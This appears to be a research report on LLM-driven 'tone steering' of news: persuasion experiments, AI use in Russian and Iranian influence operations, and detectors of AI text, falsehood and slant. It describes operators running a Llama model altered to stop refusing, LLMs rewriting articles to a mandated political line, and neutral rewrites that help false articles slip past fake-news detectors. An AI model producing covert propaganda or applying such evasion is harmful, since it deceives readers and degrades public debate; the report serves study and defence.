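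Researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states, who first used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

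Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (0.05 points on a five-point scale), while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Part of the gap arose because about 40% of the first group never encountered an argument about basic income. But even among those who did because of the experiment, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The hidden arguments were brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

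Velez and colleagues quote a similar caution from Hackenburg and colleagues, whose 2025 paper in *Science* examined political persuasion by chatbots. The most persuasive conversations in that study were long and full of information, and Hackenburg and colleagues questioned how many people would choose to have them outside a survey. A softened news report is short and contains no more information than the original, so it is more like the passing remarks than the long conversations.

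Evidence on how long such effects last is scarce. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. Opinions of social media improved by 0.168 standard deviations, and about 60% of that improvement (0.101) remained three weeks later. Here too, people had agreed to have the conversation. None of the experiments on rewritten news measured effects after the session ended.

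### Do small effects add up?

This evidence may mean that changes of tone are mostly too weak to matter, but even a tiny effect could be important when millions of people read the same report. If a softened report with two million readers persuaded one in a hundred of them to support Norland's minister, that would be 20,000 people, which could decide a close vote. Velez and colleagues estimate that eight weeks of hidden persuasion would move about 1% of votes on a basic income proposal, and they warn that effects of this size could matter in a close election. But the confidence interval for that estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero.

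A ministry can also repeat the treatment. If each report has an effect e, and a share r of it survives until the next report, the total effect approaches

e + re + r²e + … = e / (1 − r)

If 60% of a report's effect survives the three weeks until the next report, the total effect levels off at e / 0.4, or 2.5 times the effect of one report. A one-point effect would therefore grow to 2.5 points. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the effect of mild wording lasts as long as that of a conversation, and that the tenth report works as well as the first. Velez and colleagues found nothing to support the second assumption. Participants in the top third for openings in their ordinary chats had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those in the bottom third, but changed their minds no more. The weekly surveys showed no growing effect either.

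The effect on the whole country is smaller still, because not everyone reads the ministry's version. If only a fifth of Norland's public reads it, a one-point shift among readers averages out to 0.2 points across the public. Opposing accounts may cancel some of that shift, and Sudria's ministry could produce such accounts with a rewriting loop of its own.

The evidence suggests that changing only the wording has little effect on readers. Milder synonyms did not change conservatives' trust, and neutral rewrites of the FEMA article did not calm its readers. The larger effects came from new frames, arguments or events, which all change what readers are told. So the edits in Ouyang's list that are most likely to influence real people are probably those that alter the event or its meaning, which are also the most likely to make a report false.

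The second reading is most plausible for news that few people have an opinion about and few outlets cover. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because they expected opinions on it to be easier to change than opinions on a prominent issue. Farm tariff talks between two small countries may be similar. If most Sudrians see only the account that Norland's ministry wrote, they have no competing frame, and little would counteract even a weak effect.

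## What would tone steering add to an influence operation?

A covert operator could run every article through Ouyang's loop and still have no influence if nobody read them. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, simulated influence campaigns with up to 100,000 artificial users and divided each campaign into ten phases, from reconnaissance to evaluation. In their model, the platform has to make a post visible and a user has to come across it before it can change what that user believes. The simulation usefully separates writing a message from getting people to see it, but it is not evidence about real persuasion.

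For this section, an influence operation can be divided into five stages. Suppose Norland's intelligence service wants Sudrians to support lower farm tariffs and sets up a website disguised as a Sudrian newspaper.

| Stage | What the operator has to do | What the rewriting loop would change |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the message | Decide to blame high food prices on the tariffs | It predicts which version of an event readers would like better |
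| Writing | Produce enough articles to fill a newspaper site | It adds further edits and scoring to an ordinary LLM rewrite |
| Adapting to audiences | Write differently for farmers and for shoppers | It needs a classifier trained on each audience |
| Distribution | Get the articles in front of Sudrians, from a source they trust | Nothing |
| Measuring the response | Find out whether anyone read them or changed their mind | It gives a prediction beforehand, but no measurement afterwards |

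Influence operations used to need a large staff to write their content. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, 400 people at Russia's Internet Research Agency produced the posts, memes and comments for its campaign around the 2016 US election, almost 1,000 items a week at its height. That is about two and a half items per person per week, so either the count omits much of what they wrote or most of the work was not writing.

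An LLM makes the writing cheap, but the loop makes it slightly more expensive again. If each edit has a 20% chance of flipping the label, roughly the rate in Ouyang's experiment, and the loop gives up after five, the average number of edits per article is

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.4

Tone steering can take several passes, while an ordinary rewrite takes one. The loop could still save money on testing, because a classifier costs far less than a focus group. But the operator first needs a classifier suited to the target audience. Ouyang trained the public-sentiment proxy on Reddit comments, which are mostly useless for predicting how Sudrian farmers will react. By contrast, an LLM can translate an article or change its register without any data about its readers.

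### Rewriting to a political line

Storm-1516 and CopyCop are the best-documented case of LLM rewriting in an influence operation. Storm-1516 is a Russian operation that has spread invented stories since August 2023, and CopyCop is the network of fake news sites that serves it. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, counted more than 290 CopyCop sites by spring 2025 and found that they mainly publish press articles reworded by generative AI.

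Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) identifies at least 200 new sites in the network in 2025, besides 94 aimed at Germany's election that February. Most pose as local media in the United States, France or Canada. Others pose as a fact-checking organisation and publish in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, which the network had not used before. Insikt Group, the security company's research team, thinks John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer living in Moscow, very likely runs the sites with support from Russian military intelligence, the GRU.

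The GRU reportedly helped pay for the servers that run the network's LLM. In January 2025, Dougan complained at a Moscow round table that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news. The operators probably use a version of Meta's freely available Llama 3 altered so that it no longer refuses requests. Such alterations can make a model worse at following instructions, and Recorded Future suggests this is one reason the LLM's own remarks keep appearing in published articles. One article, on a site posing as an American local paper, included a remark that the model's knowledge ended in January 2023.

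Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, looked for such remarks in 2,646 French articles from 84 of the sites. They found traces of instructions or similar leftovers on 50 sites. Comments by the LLM on its task appeared in 115 articles, claims to be some kind of expert in 81 (mostly on a single site), and stray English in 42, together about 9% of the articles. The figures are approximate because another LLM did the searching and nobody checked its results against human judgement.

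The most revealing leftover is a ten-point editorial checklist at the end of one article, with the LLM's report on each point. The LLM had to rewrite a source article in French, make it look different from the original and leave out any mention of other media. It also had to condemn the French president and Ukraine's leaders and army, write favourably about Vladimir Putin, and avoid adding people the source did not mention. The source article was about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, so most of the political content had to come from the instructions. Another article in the collection blames Emmanuel Macron's government for ignoring thefts of expensive bicycles and so worsening the economy.

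Icard and colleagues conclude that the operators applied a fixed specification to the whole collection. This is plausible because the texts as a group match the instructions well, but the full checklist comes from a single article.

The checklist is evidence that the articles were rewritten to fit a political line, but not that they went through a rewriting loop. It prescribes a stance, while Ouyang's loop aims for a predicted reaction. Neither the leftovers nor the published investigations of CopyCop suggest that a classifier scored the articles or sent them back for another edit. The LLM did report that it had followed the instructions, but it was assessing its own output. The French articles are also more negative than mainstream French news, whereas Ouyang's loop tries to make negative news neutral or positive.

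The remarks left in the articles by the LLM that wrote them don't mention a classifier, but this is fairly weak evidence that the operators don't use one. A separate classifier outputs only a label, so it would leave no remarks. The leftover remarks do show that nobody read those articles carefully before they went online. An operator who misses a note about the model's knowledge cutoff is probably not adjusting the tone with much care.

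A calm tone can also serve this kind of operation. In June 2025, the CopyCop site Silver City News published an "exclusive" about a huge Russian attack on Ukraine, supposedly based on leaked NATO intelligence. According to Recorded Future, the story was probably meant to make Russia look strong after a successful Ukrainian drone raid. It ended with a note from the LLM describing the article's tone as "objective and factual".

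### What operators gain from an LLM

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares a propaganda site before and after it began using an LLM. The site, DCWeekly, posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian operation that used it to spread invented stories, including the claim that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Until September 2023, its operators filled it with articles copied from partisan outlets, mainly The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. From 20 September, they used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media.

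The researchers analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period. They chose that baseline because output had dropped in the two months before the change, and comparing with those months would have exaggerated the gain.

Faster writing is unlikely to explain the increase, since the operators had previously pasted in other people's articles, which takes almost no time. The LLM probably helped more by letting them use reports from almost anywhere, which it could translate and slant, instead of only articles that already had the right slant. Notes left in the articles mention a cynical tone towards the US government and NATO, and a preference for Republicans over Democrats. Wack and colleagues also note that other changes inside the operation may have contributed.

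They found that the range of topics grew too, using a measure called entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an article that belongs to topic i. The average H rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%, which the researchers describe as almost doubling. But they calculated H for each article and averaged the results, so it measures how many topics an article mixes. A site with a thousand articles, each on a different single topic, would score 0. The change in subject matter is clearer. A classifier scored articles from 0 to 1 on whether they mentioned guns, and the average rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October. The average for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. Both increases remained after the researchers allowed for coverage of Ukraine and Israel. The operators may have wanted more crime stories, or the new sources may have happened to carry more of them.

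Wack and colleagues tested persuasion by showing 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine. These were drawn from ten published when the site copied partisan articles and ten published after it switched to an LLM with explicit instructions to slant the news. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the articles' main claims. The older articles did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The operators therefore got more articles with no detectable loss or gain in persuasiveness.

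### Automatic scoring before publication

DCWeekly's operators also used an LLM to score text automatically, but at an earlier stage than Ouyang's loop does. The LLM rated source articles for importance. An article about alleged abuses at the US tax authority and one about a threat to police officers each scored 75. Wack and colleagues presume that the operators used the scores to pick articles for rewriting, either automatically or as a guide. The scores were not a test of how readers would react to the finished text.

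Scoring finished texts automatically is technically easy. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, had four small LLMs write 11,520 replies to Reddit discussions in the voices of eight political characters, such as an aggressive and sarcastic member of the far right. Without human involvement, another LLM running on ordinary consumer hardware gave each reply three grades from 1 to 5, for how well it matched the character's style, tone and political stance. The average of the three was the reply's fidelity score.

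This was a laboratory study, not an operator's system. Unlike Ouyang's proxy, its judge graded whether a reply sounded like the character, not whether readers would like or believe it. The judge was also a version of one of the four models that wrote the replies, so it partly graded its own work. Olejnik expects covert operators to prefer local models because commercial providers can detect and block them. CopyCop's servers fit that expectation, although DCWeekly had relied on OpenAI's model two years earlier.

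Operators on social media may have little use for a predicted reaction. Someone with a hundred fake accounts can post several versions of a message and count the likes, which are a crude measure of real reactions. A ministry communicating openly has only one chance to publish its statement on the trade talks, so a prediction is more useful to it than to a covert network.

### Distribution and credibility

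Storm-1516 seems to put most of its effort into making stories look credible and getting people to see them. VIGINUM analysed 77 of its operations up to March 2025. Thirty-five attacked Ukraine and its leaders, and the rest mostly targeted Western politicians, elections and the Russian opposition. In more than half of the 77, the operators recruited people to record a voice-over, play a whistleblower or appear in a staged scene. Some of the other videos were deepfakes, in which AI imitates a real person's face or voice.

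The operators then need someone to publish the story first. In 45 of the 77 operations, they used disposable accounts. They had spent weeks giving some of these accounts suitable interests and biographical details. In at least 18 operations, they used CopyCop's sites or accounts. They also paid outsiders who already had an audience. The person behind one X account admitted receiving 100 dollars for a post.

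In at least half of the operations, the operators next placed an article about the story in a foreign news outlet, usually in Africa or the Middle East. For example, a false story about Germany's foreign minister appeared on a disposable YouTube account on 29 July 2024 and on a Nigerian news site the next day. From 31 July, other accounts spread it with details from the Nigerian article. By then, the story seemed to come from a newspaper in the country where the events supposedly happened. Such outlets usually charge to publish these articles, and better wording would not lower the price. One of them, The South African, acknowledged that an intermediary had paid it about 620 euros to publish a story about Kenyan workers in Germany.

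Finally, pro-Russian influencers and other paid accounts spread the story. Many of the stories reach millions of views on X. A video that falsely accused Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, of sexual assault got more than five million views in under 24 hours. VIGINUM also cites Clemson University researchers who found that, in its first 48 hours, the invented claim that Zelensky had a journalist murdered appeared in 35% of the posts on X that contained his name. These figures don't show how many people believed the claims.

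CopyCop's rewritten news makes its sites look like working newspapers, so the operators have somewhere to publish an invented story when they need to. When Recorded Future examined 35 of the network's new American sites, only six had carried an original CopyCop story or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 just republished rewritten news. These articles can serve their purpose without changing anyone's mind or even being read, so running them through a sentiment classifier would be mostly wasted effort.

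Two operations that OpenAI described in October 2026 also relied heavily on distribution. OpenAI calls the Russian one "Dark Clark" and the Iranian one "Bogus Bylines" in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The Russian operators mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and appear to have controlled a body called the Social Research Center through an invented person named Mia Clark. The center employed local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Much of what it published seems to have been their own genuine research.

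The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, though they also used it to help fake leaked documents. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign content. It still placed the operation in Category 5 of a six-step scale of how far an operation's material spreads. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI had never before disrupted an operation at that level. Some of the claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. OpenAI can only see what people do with its own models, so the operators may have written more with other LLMs. Still, the company's evidence suggests that AI-written articles contributed little to the operation's reach.

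The Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists and offered articles under their names to real outlets. Nearly 100 appeared, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) notes that activity increased after the war between the United States and Iran began. They also posted AI-written comments on social media, but Antoniuk reports that these attracted little attention. The operators had more success when editors published their work for an existing readership.

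The most plausible use of tone steering in a covert operation may be in articles submitted to editors, who might accept a measured article more readily than an angry one. But Ouyang's proxy predicts how Reddit users will react to an event, not what an editor will print.

### Reports to superiors

Operators have to convince their employers as well as the public. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reports that the Russian operatives used ChatGPT to update their bosses, telling them that news outlets had picked up their false stories. Some of this was evidently true, but the operatives had a reason to exaggerate their success.

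A rewriting loop would give the operators another impressive figure to report. They could truthfully say, for example, that 70% of the month's articles had moved from a negative to a more favourable label, even if nobody outside the office had read any of them. Managers with no better measure of success might well fund the work on that basis.

### Open and defensive uses

Governments and researchers could use similar methods openly, or to counter propaganda. In *More Experiments In Automated Diplomacy*, the GDELT Project, which runs a news database, tested what it called an automated foreign ministry for Ukraine. GPT-3.5 read an article and decided whether it portrayed Ukraine negatively, for instance by suggesting that the country might lose the war. If so, GPT-3.5 had to write a point-by-point rebuttal for Facebook.

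The GPT-3.5 system handled three of four articles as intended, rebutting two pessimistic ones and leaving alone an optimistic one about Ukraine's counteroffensive. The fourth was a BBC report on Russian missile strikes that had wounded dozens of people in Kyiv. GPT-3.5 didn't classify it as explicitly negative about Ukraine, though the GDELT Project thought any human analyst would see the strikes as a bad sign for the country's prospects. Its instructions were then to stop, but it wrote an encouraging post. The GDELT Project found the posts formulaic and unpersuasive, but concluded that such a system was possible. Current LLMs write far better than GPT-3.5, so the criticism of the prose is out of date.

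GDELT's system classifies the incoming article to decide whether to respond, but it doesn't score the response. Its rebuttals are also more honest than many of Ouyang's edits in one respect, because they add a new argument and leave the original report unchanged, so readers can compare the two.

In *Suppressing the Spread of Pro-Russian Narratives on the War in Ukraine*, Kobayashi, Ben Gal and colleagues describe a method closer to the rewriting loop. They first looked for writing styles and rhetorical techniques that make replies to propaganda more persuasive, more emotionally engaging and more likely to be shared. Several LLM agents with different roles then repeatedly revised the instructions for writing replies, so that the replies would improve on all three measures.

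The researchers tested the result on X. Their system detected pro-Russian posts in English soon after they appeared and randomly assigned each one to receive either an LLM-written reply or no reply. They measured how many likes, reposts and views each original post then received. Their summary contains no results because they wrote it while the experiment was still running.

Unlike Ouyang's, this design includes a test on a real audience. Posts are randomly chosen to receive a reply, so a clear difference between the groups would be evidence that the replies caused it. But the test measures how far a post spreads, not what readers believe. A reply could also draw attention to the post it criticises and make it spread further. Kobayashi and colleagues argue that defenders of democracy need to use generative AI because authoritarian governments already do, and they plan to examine the ethics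 as part of the study. By Ördén and Pamment's standard, much would depend on whether the accounts that reply disclose who runs them.

### How much does AI add?

Sceptics argue that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown because false stories were never in short supply. People's attention is limited, most of them get their news from sources they already know, and a thousand more articles on an unknown site don't change that. A good deal of evidence supports this view. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (June 2024) found that CopyCop's AI-generated articles had received little amplification on social media. In December 2023, about a year after the launch of ChatGPT, CyberScoop described another Russian group's fake news outlet with AI-written articles and noted that it was unclear whether such material reached anyone.

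OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake research institute, supposedly based in Israel, with copied academic papers and an index of national "sovereignty" that made Russia look good. The campaign was unusually elaborate but appears to have reached relatively few people. Experiments with real readers suggest that people who do see such material seldom change their minds much.

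Operations that use AI now reach large audiences and sometimes influential people. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) examines 45 campaigns that Storm-1516 has run against Armenia since spring 2025. Their invented stories reached millions of social media users. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, reports that US Vice President JD Vance repeated one of the network's stories. VIGINUM considers Storm-1516 a significant threat to public debate in Europe.

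The two sides are partly describing different material. The rewritten news on CopyCop's sites mostly goes unread, as the sceptics would expect. The stories that reach millions are invented scandals, often with a video and a paid network to spread them. AI has helped make some of those videos, but amateur actors, bribed account holders and sponsored articles are older methods. Storm-1516's reach is therefore good evidence that influence operations deserve attention, but weaker evidence that AI-written text is the reason.

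LLMs make such a network easier to rebuild. Insikt Group first exposed CopyCop on 9 May 2024, and its operators registered 120 new websites between 10 and 12 May. Without an LLM, they would have to fill those sites with copied news, which is easy to trace, or hire writers. Wack and colleagues similarly observe that DCWeekly's operators soon had several near-identical sites running after journalists exposed it. This benefit comes from ordinary rewriting and requires no classifier.

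*Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question. Tone steering concerns quality, and its value depends on the size of the audience. Suppose steering an article's tone doubles its effect, so that the article persuades two readers in a hundred instead of one. On a fake Sudrian newspaper site with 400 readers, that adds four people. In a national news agency report carried by papers with 400,000 readers, it adds 4,000. If the method works at all, it will be most useful to those who already have a large audience, such as ministries, state broadcasters and news agencies.

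## Can steered news be detected?

A Sudrian editor who receives the mild report of the trade talks could test whether an LLM wrote it, whether it is false, and whether it is slanted compared with other reports of the same talks. Each test needs a different kind of detector, and a positive result on one implies little about the others. The table gives the correct answers for four invented versions of the report.

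| Version | Did an LLM write or reword it? | Is it false? | Is it slanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A press officer softens the report by hand | No | No | Yes |
| The rewriting loop softens it without changing any facts | Yes | No | Yes |
| The loop softens it and invents a new chief negotiator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A reporter has an LLM correct the grammar of a balanced report | Yes | No | No |

A perfect detector of LLM text would flag the reporter who only wanted the grammar corrected, and miss the press officer.

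### Did an LLM write it?

Commercial detectors are now very good at recognising text written entirely by an LLM. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested two of them, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 human-written and 200 AI-generated texts, including news articles. Both classified all 400 correctly, but with only 200 human texts, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 1%.

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran the AI detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It flagged 9.1% as wholly or partly AI-generated. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram, but they also ran it on 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when hardly anyone was writing with an LLM, and it flagged only five. False alarms therefore can't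 explain much of the 9.1%.

About 43% of the flagged articles mixed human and AI writing, and detectors' results differ more often on such text. In a sample of 1,000 articles, GPTZero matched 98.4% of Pangram's "human" labels but only 78.4% of its "AI-generated" labels. Russell and colleagues think the two products treat mixed text differently.

Ouyang's loop edits existing text rather than generating it from scratch. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) examined how closely such edited text resembles ordinary LLM writing. They had three LLMs edit 1,000 human-written texts in many ways, including changing the tone, and measured 14 features of style, such as vocabulary variety. They report the results as an AUC, which here is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen AI text higher than a randomly chosen human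 one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The stylistic features separated human texts from fully generated ones with an AUC of 0.97, but from AI-edited ones with an AUC of only 0.80. EditLens, a detector designed for edited text, separated human texts from edited ones with an AUC of 0.97. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of human texts, it detected 91% of the edited ones. The texts came from Wikipedia, WikiHow, Reddit and research abstracts, so the figures for news may differ.

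Detection accuracy also depends on the language, which matters for diplomatic news. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that Binoculars, a freely available detector, recognised only about 15% of the non-English AI-generated texts in their benchmark.

Newer detectors try to measure how much an LLM changed. *MixDetect* (2026) scores each word and defines the overall amount of AI editing as

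S = Q × M

where Q is the share of words affected and M is the average strength of the edits to those words. If an LLM lightly changes half the words in a report (M = 0.2), S is 0.1. If it completely replaces a tenth of them (M = 1), S is also 0.1. Neither number measures slant. Replacing "collapsed" with "ended" barely raises S but changes the frame of the Norland report, while a thorough grammar correction raises S a good deal and may leave the frame alone.

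### Is it false?

A fact-checker compares an article's claims with evidence. The softened Norland report should pass because all its claims are true, and evidence can't show that a choice of verbs or an order of sentences is false.

Many automatic fake-news detectors learn from articles labelled real or fake, then judge new ones by their wording rather than by checking evidence. This makes them sensitive to tone, as Tahmasebi and colleagues showed by using an LLM to change the tone of articles already known to be real or fake.

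They report results as F1, which combines a label's precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of cases found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if both are high. Tahmasebi and colleagues calculated it for the labels "real" and "fake" and averaged the two.

In their first test, they rewrote real articles in a negative tone and fake ones in a positive tone. On political articles, the F1 of RoBERTa, a language model closely related to BERT, fell from 81.3 to 59.8. SheepDog, a detector trained to ignore a publisher's style, fell from 89.9 to 78.4. Two general-purpose LLMs with no special training for the task lost only about five points each, but they had started lower, at 72.7 and 58.4.

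They then tested which tone made fake articles hardest to recognise, using Llama 3.1, the better of the two LLMs, as the detector. It had correctly identified 22 of 45 fake political articles in their original form. It classified 10 of those 22 as real after a neutral rewrite, 4 after a positive one and 2 after a negative one. Neutral rewrites were also the hardest to recognise in a larger set of celebrity gossip, where Llama 3.1 classified 128 of 267 fakes as real after a neutral rewrite and at most 34 after a positive or negative one.

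Llama's results on the neutral political articles also illustrate how F1 works. The set contained 45 real and 45 fake articles. Llama labelled 21 articles as fake, and 16 of them were. Its precision was therefore 76% (16 of 21) and its recall 36% (16 of 45), which combine to give an F1 of 0.48 for fake articles. Its F1 for real articles was 0.70, so the average was 0.59.

Llama seems to have been more likely to label an article real when its tone was calm. It also labelled 12 or 13 real political articles fake after a positive or negative rewrite, but only 5 after a neutral one. If Ouyang's loop invented a conciliatory negotiator and stopped when the classifier reported a neutral tone, the article would be false, but a detector of this kind would be more likely to accept it than an angry article with the same invention.

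Tahmasebi and colleagues' remedy was to train Llama on articles rewritten in a neutral tone, and to have an LLM neutralise every new article before Llama classified it. On the neutral political articles, F1 rose from 59.3 with untrained Llama to 87.8 with the trained version, close to the best scores on unaltered articles. Training on any labelled articles would probably have produced some of that gain, and the comparison doesn't include a version of Llama trained on the unaltered ones. SheepDog scored 83.0 on the same test, a difference of four articles out of 90.

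Writing style may affect the judgments of more recent LLMs less. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* reports that Gemini 3 Flash labelled none of 50 true articles fake, and only one after an LLM restyled them as harder news. But the test included no fake articles, so it can't show whether a neutral tone would help one pass as true.

A detector trained to ignore tone judges truth better, but it cannot detect tone steering because it should give both Norland reports the same verdict.

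### Is it slanted?

The simplest way to look for slant is to ask an LLM whether an article is slanted. *Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (Liu, 2026) tested this on 60 news articles. An LLM wrote nine versions of each without changing the facts. Some versions used loaded words, some made one actor more prominent in the grammar, and others changed the order of the information. Three other LLMs then read one article at a time and reported whether and how it was framed.

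| LLM | Named the correct type and direction of framing | Reported framing in unaltered articles |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 13% | 17% |
| Qwen | 13% | 25% |
| Kimi | 31% | 75% |

Kimi detected the most framing but also flagged about three-quarters of the unaltered articles. Some of those flags may have been correct, because ordinary news articles also contain framing. All three LLMs were best at detecting loaded words and much worse at detecting changes of order, such as moving Norland's March meeting to the first sentence. When Liu asked them to rewrite the articles with as little framing as possible, they reversed only 4% to 7% of the recorded changes, so an editor can't rely on an LLM to restore the original emphasis either.

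An LLM that evaluates news can be influenced by how the news is framed. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, asked four Chinese LLMs to rate headlines about the same events on five-point scales. A positive frame lowered the rated severity of an event by 0.34 to 0.52 points. The LLMs rated positive headlines as somewhat more misleading than plain ones. They rated passive versions as the least misleading, although a passive sentence can hide who was responsible. Giving the LLMs the full article as well as the headline reduced the distortion in their severity ratings by 54% to 80%.

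The full article helps reveal a misleading headline because it supplies facts that the headline leaves out. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) finds misleading news previews by judging them against the full article. The article itself has no fuller version to be checked against, so a detector has to compare it with other reports of the same event. *What's in the News?* (Zhukova, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) proposed such a system, which would compare the information that articles include and omit, and the sources they use.

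Quotations are the easiest part to compare, because they should match word for word. If four papers quote Sudria's minister as saying "We made some progress" and a fifth has "We made excellent progress", somebody has made a mistake or altered the quotation. The check seems worthwhile, because when Russell and colleagues manually reviewed 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated, they found invented or false claims in 41 of them, typically fabricated quotations, incorrect statistics or wrong dates. Only 5 of 100 articles labelled human-written contained such claims. Quotations in diplomatic news are often translated, though, and two honest translators may choose different words.

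Omissions are harder to detect because every report leaves out nearly everything that happened. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) counts an omission as bias if a reasonable reader would need the missing facts to interpret the main claim fairly, even when every stated fact is true. By that definition, omitting the farm tariffs from the Norland report is probably biased, but omitting the hotel's name is not. Many cases are less clear, and a program has no neutral way to decide them.

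Occasionally a reader can tell from the text alone that something has been left out. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) describes a German newspaper's report on a poll about the public broadcaster ARD. The newspaper wrote that only half of those surveyed considered ARD's political programmes balanced and that 22% thought they leaned left. A careful reader will notice that the other 28% are missing. Usually there is no such clue, and the reader needs outside knowledge of the event.

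Automatic fact-checkers have struggled with such cases. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) describes one whose F1 score for claims with conflicting or cherry-picked evidence was close to zero, partly because fewer than 7% of its training examples were in that category. LLMs have improved a great deal since then, but any detector that learns from examples is still limited by the shortage of clear ones.

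Comparing reports also can't reveal a fact that all of them leave out. *NewsLens* (2026) uses LLMs to list what articles omit under each of two political framings, and what is missing from both. In coverage of Kashmir, neither framing addressed independent verification of the casualty figures or the long-term prospects for a diplomatic solution. Such gaps may be the most important ones, but a program needs knowledge from outside the reports to find them. NewsLens was tried on a small set of articles collected by hand, so it is unclear how reliably it finds these gaps.

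A program that searches for contradictions would miss most differences in framing. *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026) examines reporting on the Russo-Ukrainian war and finds that outlets rarely rebut each other openly. They select different facts and attribute them to different sources. For example, Russian media might describe an airstrike as a precise attack on a military target, while Western media cite eyewitnesses who dispute this. Most agreement was between outlets on the same geopolitical side. The program's result therefore depends on which reports it compares, and a report that differs from the majority isn't necessarily the slanted one. If most papers copied "collapsed" from a single agency story, a report with a milder word might be more accurate.

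Copying is common. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) linked 18.9% of 200,000 English-language news articles to a near-copy at another outlet, a figure it describes as a minimum. Counting copies as separate sources can badly mislead an LLM judge. An older model, phi4, accepted 21% of false claims about invented people when given a single report of each, and 90% when given the same report from three outlets. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro was less affected by identical copies, but it accepted every false claim when the three reports were worded differently.

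If LLMs reword Norland's version for a dozen sites, a careless comparison of the sites could make it look like the majority view. Ordinary similarity checks look for shared phrases, and they linked none of the LLM-reworded copies to their originals. Metales and colleagues instead counted new names, because an independent report usually mentions people, places or organisations that the earlier one did not, and a reworded copy usually doesn't. This test separated LLM rewrites from independent reports with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, but it recognised only 17% of naturally occurring articles derived from the same source. No test of copying can detect outlets that separately agree to publish the same false claim.

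### How many alarms would be right?

Even a good detector raises many false alarms if steered articles are rare. Suppose a monitoring service checks 10,000 articles, of which 1% are steered. Its detector has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of the steered articles, and it wrongly flags 2% of the others. (These rates are invented.) It catches 95 of the 100 steered articles and raises 198 false alarms among the other 9,900. The share of correct alarms is

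95 / (95 + 198) ≈ 32%

So only about one flag in three is right.

The framing detectors in Liu's experiment are much worse than this. DeepSeek had the lowest false-alarm rate, at 17%. At that rate, the service would raise about 1,650 false alarms, and even with 95% sensitivity, only about one alarm in 18 would be correct.

Detectors of LLM text have far fewer false alarms, but they detect the use of an LLM, not steering. If 9% of honest articles involve an LLM, as Pangram's results for American newspapers suggest, a perfect detector would flag about 890 honest articles along with the 100 steered ones, so only about one flagged article in ten would be steered.

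Judging a whole site is easier than judging one article, because the evidence accumulates. On an honest site with 30 articles, the detector with the 2% false-alarm rate would raise 0.6 false alarms on average, and the chance of five or more is about 1 in 3,000. If half the articles were steered, it would flag about 15. This assumes that the errors are independent, which is optimistic, because an honest site with an unusual house style might trigger the same false alarm on every page.

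### What a network of sites reveals

Researchers can learn much more from a network, as the French CopyCop articles show. Icard and colleagues compared the 2,646 articles with 2,385 from 12 mainstream French news sources, chosen because they covered similar subjects.

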